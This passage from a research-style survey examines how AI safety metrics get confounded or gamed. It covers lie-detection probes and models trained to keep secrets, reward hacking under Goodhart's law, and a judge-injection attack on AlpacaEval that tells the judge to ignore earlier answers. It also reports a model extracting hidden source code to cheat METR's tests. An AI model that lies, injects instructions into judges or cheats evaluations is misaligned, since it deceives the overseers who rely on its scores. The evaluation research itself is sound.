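Checking whether the answer was wrong detected unfaithful reasoning at least as well as any of the purpose-built metrics, and only the language-model judge did better. Human annotators judged 45% of reasoning chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with right answers, and chains with wrong answers made up 69% of all unfaithful chains.

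The second row tests the same idea as Lanham and colleagues' score, that reasoning is unfaithful if the answer doesn't depend on it. An AUROC below 0.5 means the metric ranks cases in the wrong order more often than the right one. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has truly solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a model that has written a justification for a given answer may need every step. The AUROC was 0.333 among right answers alone, so mixing right and wrong answers does not fully explain the reversal.

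The labels may contain the same nuisance, because the annotators could probably see whether an answer was right and may have been more suspicious of wrong ones. To check the reversal without annotators, Angdembay and colleagues collected cases in which a hint had changed a model's wrong answer to the right one and the chain of thought never mentioned the hint. The step-removal metric's ranking was reversed here too, with AUROCs of 0.389 and 0.251 for two models. But the comparison cases were problems the models could solve unaided, which favours the same result, so this confirmation is weaker than it appears.

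A model's confidence can also distort a faithfulness measure. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) studied a measure that hides the question from the model while it writes its answer, so the model sees only its chain of thought. If this changes the answer probabilities a lot, the chain of thought must have left out something the model used. The measure expresses the change as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In a model trained to repair code, the result depended strongly on entropy, which is how uncertain the model was about the answer.

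A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that hiding the question lowers the log-odds of a yes-or-no answer by 1. If the model was 50% sure, its confidence falls to 27% and the divergence is 0.120. If it was 99% sure, its confidence falls to 97.3% and the divergence is 0.007. The same shift in log-odds produces a divergence 17 times smaller in the confident model, so its reasoning looks more complete. In Jia and colleagues' real data, however, the measure did not simply rise or fall with entropy.

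Another measure, which hides the chain of thought, ranked two models in the wrong order, based on how often each reported following a hint (89.4% for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B). Gradient-based measures, which estimate how much a tiny change in the question or the reasoning would affect the answer, ranked the two correctly and varied more smoothly with entropy. With only two models, though, a random ranking would be correct half the time.

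### Restricting the test instead of dividing

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, try to keep capability out of the score by counting only correct answers to hard questions. A model probably needs to write out its reasoning on hard questions, and a confused chain of thought on a failed question may reflect a lack of ability. They have a language model rate the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person could follow it) and coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer), which are more modest measures than faithfulness.

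The five models tested scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. The ratings dropped sharply when the researchers scrambled the text or removed important steps, so the grader does not just give everything a high score.

This approach has no denominator that changes with accuracy, but accuracy still determines which questions count. A weak model mostly solves easier questions, for which it may need little written reasoning, while a strong model also solves the hardest ones. Comparing models only on questions that all of them solved would reduce this problem but make the test smaller. The questions also have to get harder over time, because later models may not need written reasoning on questions where a 2025 model did.

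Leaving out wrong answers also means the score can support claims only about right answers. On Angdembay and colleagues' benchmark, doing so would remove more than two thirds of the chains of thought that people had judged unfaithful. Unfaithfulness is also harder to detect when the answer is wrong, since their language-model judge had an AUROC of 0.679 on wrong answers and 0.830 on right ones.

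## Building test data in which the features come apart

Adjusting a score for a nuisance feature works only if that feature and the target sometimes differ in the data. If the two always occur together, no analysis can show which one a metric responds to, and more examples of the same kind don't help. The evaluator needs new cases in which one feature occurs without the other. For example, in many experiments on honesty, models lie only when someone has told them to.

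### The empty cells

Suppose a researcher collects 200 answers to test a lie detector.

| | Model lies | Model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed to lie | 100 | 0 |
| Not instructed to lie | 0 | 100 |

A detector that responds only to lies and one that responds only to the instruction give the same output on all 200 answers, so no statistic calculated from those outputs can distinguish them. For example, both have an AUROC of 1 because they score every lie above every honest answer.

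Filling the other two cells separates them. Let $a$ be the share of lies that the model told under instruction, and $b$ the share of honest answers that it gave despite the instruction. The lie detector's AUC stays at 1, while the instruction detector's is

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}.$$

| Instructed lies | Uninstructed lies | Honest despite instruction | Honest without instruction | AUC of the instruction detector |
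|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.00 |

A crossed design includes answers for every combination of the features. With 50 answers for each combination, whether the model was instructed to lie is uncorrelated with whether it lied, and the instruction detector does no better than chance. With only ten answers for each of the rarer combinations, the detector still has an AUC of 0.90, although it misses every uninstructed lie.

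### Separating honesty from accuracy

Many tests described as measuring honesty check only whether a model's statements are true, which depends on what the model knows. Scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, for example, closely follow general capability. Suppose model A believes the right answer to 90% of yes-or-no questions but contradicts its belief 30% of the time, while model B believes the right answer to only 60% but always says what it believes. A's statements are true in $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 66\%$ of cases and B's in 60%, so A scores higher on a factual test even though it lies and B never does.

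Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate the two properties by measuring belief on its own. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false about the proposition, for instance in a press statement. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no propositions two indirect questions check that the answers are consistent.
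2. A language model works out which value of the proposition each reply asserts, if any.
3. A program compares these values. The model lied if its statement under pressure contradicts its belief, and it is accurate if its belief matches the truth.

If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief about that proposition. The honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie, so evasive answers and cases of no belief also count toward it.

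The table gives percentages for four of the models, all released by early 2025. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of lies among cases where the model either stated or contradicted its belief.

| Model | States its belief | Lies | Evades or has no belief | Honesty score | Accuracy | Lies among clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 36 |
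| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 78.6 | 67 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 72.5 | 82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 23.0 | 49 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated its belief more often than any other model tested. But Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score because in 73% of cases it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict. Among the clear cases, it lied more often than Claude. The last column is also flawed because it leaves out evasive answers, and declining to write a false press statement may be the right response.

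Across 27 models, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with training compute, while the honesty score had one of −0.60. Larger models also pass the consistency checks more often, so they have more beliefs to contradict. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the negative correlation became weaker. It disappeared on a stricter version that runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts any lie. The data therefore support the claim that larger models were not more honest, but only weakly support the claim that they lied more.

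### Does a neutral question reveal a belief?

MASK treats an answer as a belief if the model gives it consistently and without pressure. This test is reasonable for the poverty rate, which a model has no obvious motive to hide. It would fail for a fact that the model conceals from everyone, such as a hidden goal, because its answers without pressure would contain the same lie and the model would appear honest.

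A pressure prompt could also change what the model believes instead of making it lie. The designers left out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, but many of the remaining prompts assign the model a role. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that role-play may lead a model to sincerely adopt a false belief, so its statement would not be a lie under the usual definition.

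Two checks suggest the labels are mostly right. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers, with a prompt meant to remove the pressure to lie. Its reports of having lied matched the labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. One label in six or seven may still be wrong. MASK also covers only false statements, not misleading omissions.

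### A truth probe that seemed to fail

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its internal activity, often by taking a weighted sum of the activity at one layer. Researchers train probes on examples with known labels and hope to use them as lie detectors. A probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, so combinations of features missing from the training data cause the same ambiguity as combinations missing from a test.

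*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to separate correlated features. The model's instructions contain a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit, and the model earns a reward for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with a letter from a code that changes on every trial, so no letter always stands for the truth.

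Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is supposed to be truthful. The true bit and the prescribed answer are then identical, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit, so if the probe's AUC there is $x$ for the true bit, it is $1 - x$ for the prescribed answer.

In a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals on every trial, the ally-trained probe had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true bit. The model's internal activity still contained that information, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activity. Someone who mistook the ally-trained probe for a truth probe might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

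Checking the probe on more ally conversations would not have revealed the problem. Under one set of instructions for Llama-3.1-8B, two probes scored perfectly on ally trials held out from training, but their AUCs on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986.

The probe trained on both kinds of conversation also had twice as many examples, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Because the instructions state the bit, this probe may also be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything resembling a belief. When models had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still recover it in one Gemma model, but only from the later layers. None of the models tested on this version reliably lied to rivals.

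A common method of training lie-detection probes leaves some combinations of features out of the data. The model reads the same unfinished factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive. The statement stops before it becomes true or false, so the training data contain no finished lies and the probe can learn only the effect of the instruction.

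In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the words the probe reads. The pair of instructions alone explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC. With the standard pair, the AUC on MASK's questions about well-known facts was 0.374, which is worse than chance. A pair about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697, though the researchers picked that pair after seeing how every pair did on those questions. Jayabahu claims only that an AUC below chance can't by itself show that a model has lost track of the truth, and does not claim that perfect aliasing caused the low result.

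### True and false answers under one prompt

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 responses from three models. For each question, the model gave a true answer as an ordinary assistant and a false one in character.

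In these data the prompt alone reveals which answers are false. The researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the prompt. But the true answer is then both unlikely and out of character. They built three more sets of questions in which the true answer was always the less likely one, always contradicted the character's private belief, or always broke an instruction. In one question from the last set, the model is told to give $7 + 6$ in square brackets, and the probe compares the true "(13)" with the false "[11]".

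The table gives AUCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier training methods (one adapted to chat) and for a new probe by the same researchers. A value near 0 means the probe ranks false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Truth is unlikely | Truth contradicts the character's belief | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
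| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first column suggests the four earlier methods are about equally good. The second shows two of them depended heavily on the prompt. In the last column, all four fall far below chance, which suggests they score obedience as honesty. Only one earlier probe did well on that test, and it ranked answers in the wrong order on the original data.

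The new probe's training set includes questions that the model is told to answer incorrectly, so obedience and truth conflict in part of the data. The probe's perfect results in the last three columns are weaker evidence than they look, because the training data was designed to remove those confounders. The 0.98 result under a shared character prompt is better evidence, since the probe had not trained on such characters.

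Whether these probes failed at lie detection also depends on how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because the user receives the same false content whether or not the character believes it. Under the usual definition, a flat-earther character who sincerely believes the earth is flat is not lying when it says so, and a probe that follows the character's belief would be correct. This objection does not apply to the bracket test, where the model does not play a character.

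### Models trained to keep a secret

Developers care most about lies that a model learned to tell in training, but it is doubtful whether the responses labeled as such lies really are lies. A model trained to deny something may be lying, may have come to believe the denial, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models built to study such lies and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

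The researchers therefore trained 13 new models and looked for the hidden belief in each model's chain of thought. One set of models believes that the user is a woman, or that the user is a man, but denies knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief was more than a memorised reply, the researchers gave the models new tasks, such as translating into languages in which the speaker's gender changes the grammar. The models acted on the belief in 60% to 78% of these cases on average, depending on the base model. The researchers also asked control questions in the same format about things the models really did not know, such as the user's hair colour.

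The next table compares detectors on these models and on models whose prompt tells or encourages them to lie about trivia. Balanced accuracies are medians, and chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, prompted | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
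| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the thresholds. The instruction-trained probe still scored lies higher than honest answers 75% of the time, but a threshold chosen on ordinary conversations no longer fell between the two sets of scores.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the trained models lie about different subjects and for a different reason. Cooney and colleagues tested one missing combination by prompting ordinary models to keep the gender secret. The instruction-trained probe and the classifier were near chance on these models too, so the models' training cannot fully explain why both failed. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, which suggests that training caused its decline.

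A fourth detector, a language model that reads the chain of thought, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. That figure is inflated because the researchers kept only responses whose chain of thought showed the belief. They also point out that verifying test data is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a kind of lie detection, so any verified test set contains only lies that some method can already detect.

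These results are for particular detectors and don't establish what probes in general can do. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes with more capacity and more varied training data are highly effective on the same kind of secret-keeping models. In one test, two models both deny having a particular hidden goal, but one is telling the truth and the other is lying. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUC of 0.995, though the visible text had the same structure in both.

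### What a pooled AUC can hide

Results for each cell can differ greatly from the combined figure. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a probe on scenarios in which an assistant knows something embarrassing and a user asks about it. Across all lies, the AUC was 0.94 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.98 for Llama 3.3 70B. But at the threshold intended for use, the probe flagged only 9% of the lies that the 8B model told without being instructed to deceive, and only 2% of those from the 70B model.

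The pooled AUCs are high because such lies were rare (271 of 2,979 for the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 for the larger). A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and guessed at random on the others would have pooled AUCs of $1 - 0.5 \times 271/2979 = 0.95$ and $1 - 0.5 \times 122/2928 = 0.98$.

Unprompted lies might occur in harder scenarios, so the researchers compared each lie with the truthful answer to the same scenario. The detector scored the lie higher in 90% to 100% of pairs when the lie was instructed, but in only 53% to 72% when it was unprompted.

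The lies still differ in subtlety between the cells. The unprompted ones relied on omission and euphemism, and some included the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. In one pair, both answers include, in nearly the same words, the fact that explosives passed through a shipping system undetected. The detector's scores for the two differ by less than 0.01, which is hard to call a failure when the answers are so similar. Separating the effect of the instruction from the effect of subtlety would require blatant unprompted lies and subtle instructed ones.

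A smaller study found a much narrower gap. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed lies had an AUC of 0.918 on the resulting spontaneous lies, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. This was the best result among several choices of which words to apply the probe to. Transfer failed when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. The probe trained on instructed lies correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions, compared with 93% and 77% for the probe trained on spontaneous lies. The two studies used different scenarios and judges, so it remains uncertain how well detectors of instructed lies transfer to spontaneous ones.

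### What each design costs

The number of cells in a crossed design doubles with each binary nuisance feature, so truth and one nuisance feature make four cells, while truth and three make 16. Testing one nuisance feature at a time needs fewer cells but can miss the effects of combinations. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' special test sets, but its AUC was 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character prompt. The researchers take this as a sign of further confounders, though several known ones acting together might also explain it.

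Some combinations of features are also hard to collect, because models seldom lie unprompted and usually lie when told to, so researchers often insert answers that the model did not write. In *Telling FIBS*, many training examples contain a true or false answer, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an inserted "Yes" or "No". All four combinations occur, so "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one. This balances the words across honest and deceptive examples, but a model's internal activity while it reads an inserted lie may differ from its activity when it produces a lie itself. Training a probe on both honest and deceptive conversations also requires labelled lies, and a developer may have none from a model that nobody has caught lying.

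Matched pairs, such as a true and a false answer to the same question, remove differences in topic and difficulty. Writing them is slow, and automatic rewriting can change more than the intended feature. Comparing scores only within pairs can also make a detector look better than it would in use, where one threshold applies to every question. Suppose the honest and dishonest answers to one question score 0.2 and 0.3, and those to another score 0.6 and 0.7. The lie scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold that catches both lies also flags the honest answer at 0.6.

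A control task varies the nuisance feature but not the target, so a good detector should do no better than chance. Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value for the secret bit and therefore could not be lies. Probes still distinguished honest instructions from deceptive ones, so success at that task does not show that a probe detects lies. The control works only if the target is absent. Natarajan and colleagues argue that probes trained on such instructions capture an intention to deceive, and a model could have that intention while writing a harmless sentence. Jayabahu's result would then count against a probe meant to detect false statements, but not one meant to detect deceptive intent.

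Reporting each cell separately takes almost no extra analysis, but the rare cells must contain enough cases. If a detector catches none of ten unprompted lies, the 95% interval for its true detection rate still extends up to 31%. If it catches none of 100, the upper end is about 4%.

All of these designs make the test less natural. People don't use lie detectors to catch wrong sums in square brackets, and Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues acknowledge that most of their own data are artificial. Failure on a constructed test can still reveal that a detector depends on the wrong feature, as the bracket test did, but success is weaker evidence. For example, Cooney and colleagues trained their secret-keeping models on edited transcripts from models prompted to keep secrets, so a detector that works on the trained models might still miss lies that a model learned to tell in some other way.

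## Testing whether a metric survives being optimised

A metric can pass every check on existing models and still fail once someone tries to raise the score. Existing models show only how the target property and the nuisance feature have varied so far. A developer who wants a higher score, or a training process that rewards one, can change the nuisance feature alone, in a way not seen in any earlier model.

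In the two-variable model, $S = 0.3T + 0.7N$, and $T$ and $N$ correlate at 0.8 across past models. If a developer raises $N$ by 3 standard deviations and leaves $T$ unchanged, the score rises by $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$, or about 2.2 of its standard deviations. A regression of $T$ on $S$ among past models has a slope of $0.86/0.916 = 0.94$, so it predicts that $T$ has improved by $0.94 \times 2.1 \approx 2.0$, even though $T$ has not changed.

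### How optimisation breaks a correlation

Researchers call the general problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens, all of which can affect a safety metric.

Picking a high scorer does the least damage. If a company picks the highest-scoring of 20 models from the past population, the winner's score is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Its expected level of $T$ is $0.90 \times 1.87 = 1.68$, which is still much better than average. The shortfall is called regressional Goodhart, and it affects every imperfect metric because selecting for a high score also selects for whatever else raises the score.

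Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the score into a range where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. In the protein-design test described at the start, Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request, so its successor could raise the refusal rate only by refusing more of the other requests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that these failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change is abrupt.

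Optimising a metric further can become useless for the target, or it can make the target worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of differences between the metric and the target, and that long tails, where extreme differences are more common, make the strong form more likely.

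Raising $N$ by 3 standard deviations is an example of causal Goodhart, in which someone intervenes on a cause of the score that does not affect the target. $N$ has the larger weight, so if a unit of effort can raise either feature by one, spending it on $N$ raises the score more than twice as much. A developer who cared only about the score would work on $N$ unless it were at least 2.3 times as hard to change as $T$.

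The person who intervenes is often not the person who chose the metric, which makes the failure adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant recount a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A regulator who required every developer to reach a minimum $S$ would give them a similar incentive to raise $N$.

### Correlated proxies

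The same failure occurs in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn more reward. The reward is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a reasonable proxy by its relation to the true reward under a base policy, which is how the system behaves before optimisation. Let $R$ be the true reward and $\tilde{R}$ the proxy, with means $m$ and $\tilde{m}$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\tilde{\sigma}$ over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

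$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde{R} - \tilde{m}}{\tilde{\sigma}} \cdot \frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right] = r > 0.$$

Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes, and the two correlate under the base policy, where all the cars drive as people do. The optimised cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

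By this definition, raising $N$ without changing the target $T$ is not reward hacking, because $T$ does not fall below its starting level. An evaluator who also wants to detect gains in $N$ that leave $T$ unchanged needs a stricter threshold.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the new policy for behaving in ways that were rare under the base policy, where nobody has evidence that the proxy works. They prove that the gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is at least

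$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{gain in proxy} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where the gain in the proxy is also in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved. If $\mu$ is how often each combination of situation and action occurs, then $\chi^2 = \sum \mu_{\text{new}}^2/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$.

The bound also applies to the two-variable model if $T$ and $N$ are normally distributed properties of one model's answers, with the same correlation of 0.8. Training shifts the averages of $T$ and $N$ by the amounts shown.

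| Change in N | Change in T | Gain in score, in standard deviations | Guaranteed change in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
| +0.3 | +0.24 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| +3 | +2.4 | 2.95 | −41 |

The first two changes raise the score by similar amounts, but only the second preserves the past relationship between the features and is therefore guaranteed to improve $T$. In the last row, $T$ improves by 2.4, but the new answers are so unlike the old ones that the guarantee is useless. The bound can certify small steps from the base policy but not large ones, even when they improve $T$.

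Developers of chat models already use a penalty of this type based on the KL divergence. It penalises behaviour that was very rare in the base model less heavily than $\chi^2$ does. For example, if a model starts giving an answer half the time that the base model gave 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 1.6 and $\chi^2$ is 24. If the base model gave it only 0.01% of the time, these rise to 3.9 and about 2,500.

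Laidlaw and colleagues penalise changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changed the actions but led to dangerous glucose levels. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
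|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty, every policy improved on it, though the pandemic policy improved only about a tenth as much as it did when trained on the true reward. For the chat model, results under the two penalties differed by less than the variation between runs. Its "true reward" was also only a larger reward model, and the researchers found that enough optimisation could hack that model too.

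The results show each penalty at its best strength, and finding that strength required the true reward, which a real developer would not have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This leads to a tighter guarantee,

$$r \times \text{gain in proxy} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\text{gain in proxy})^2},$$

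which is 0.23 instead of 0.18 in the second row of the worked example. Their policies did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the worst case and about as well on the true reward. But someone still has to choose $r$, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled method for this exists.

A correlation measured on a model's ordinary answers supports the metric only for similar answers. If a newly trained model scores much higher and writes answers the old model would almost never have written, evaluators should check the metric again on those answers.

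### Constant answers that beat real models

Some answers can score well by exploiting the scorer, even when they are unrelated to the question. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which give the same answer to every question, on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares each answer with a baseline model's.

The researchers first tried persuasive texts, such as a claim that the response met every criterion, and these won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote a single answer to use for every question, which imitated the format of the judge's input. It told the judge to ignore the earlier answers and supplied a fake instruction, "Output nothing", with two empty answers to compare. Finally, they added a meaningless prefix and improved it by trying many random changes and keeping those the judge favoured.

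| Entry | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Best verified real model, October 2024 | 51.3% | 57.5% |
| Constant answer with a false form | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| The same, with the optimised prefix | 76.9% | 86.5% |

Length control raised the score for cheating with a constant answer, because the answer was short and the correction compensated for its brevity. Correcting for one nuisance feature does not protect a metric against another, and can increase the reward for exploiting it.

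Keeping the test questions secret would not have helped, since Zheng and colleagues optimised the prefix on other instructions. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, they also optimised a prefix against reworded versions of the form, and its length-corrected win rate on the original form was still 92.1%. A filter for improbable text missed the version without the prefix.

These judges are now old, but later ones had a related weakness. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied judges that decide whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. They noticed the weakness when a training run collapsed. The model had learned to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking them correct.

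Zhao and colleagues then tested ten near-empty responses, including a single colon, on questions from many subjects. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted them as correct 66% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 51%, GPT-4o 10%, and o1 and Claude 4 less than 1%. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, attributes the weakness to judges solving the question themselves instead of evaluating the answer. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably.

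Retraining the judge worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The new judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, none of which appeared in the added data. The smaller judge's verdicts on ordinary answers closely matched people's (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), so it had not just learned to reject everything. When *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) attached specially chosen tokens to realistic wrong solutions, this retrained judge accepted none of them, while one Llama-based judge accepted 58%.

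These experiments concern helpfulness and mathematics, and the rates may differ for judges of honesty or harm. The same attacks are still worth trying on the language models that evaluate answers in StrongREJECT and MASK.

### Choosing the best of many submissions

A developer can raise a published score without improving any model by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena's rankings and found that a few companies could test versions privately and withhold the scores. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submitted models to the Arena.

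Two identical copies of one model, submitted as a test, scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 21 points on either side, so noise explains the difference. With that much noise, submitting 27 identical copies and keeping the highest score would overstate the model's true level by about 22 points on average.

Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Here the developer could gain from real differences as well as noise. Singh and colleagues' simulations also show that the best score rises with the number of versions, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions but about 50 for 20.

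Noise and nuisance features need different remedies. Collecting new votes for the winner would remove the 22 points that came from luck. But if the winner scored well because Arena users like its style, it would score well on the new votes too, and only a measure unaffected by style could show that nothing else had improved.

Training on data from the Arena had a much larger effect. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training set from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data had limited benefit on other tasks. Because the same training data can raise both scores, ArenaHard may not independently confirm an Arena score, even though the two rankings correlate at 0.986.

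### When the model cheats on the test

A model can exploit a test even if its developer never planned for it to. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. This is a measure of capability, but METR also uses such evidence to judge risks, including whether a model could fully automate AI research.

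GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating among the public models METR had tested in this set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended on how it scored such attempts.

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
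|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The lowest estimate of GPT-5.6's ability puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. This estimate may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. It may also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. Discarding malformed outputs can distort a robustness score in a similar way.

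METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Running the test

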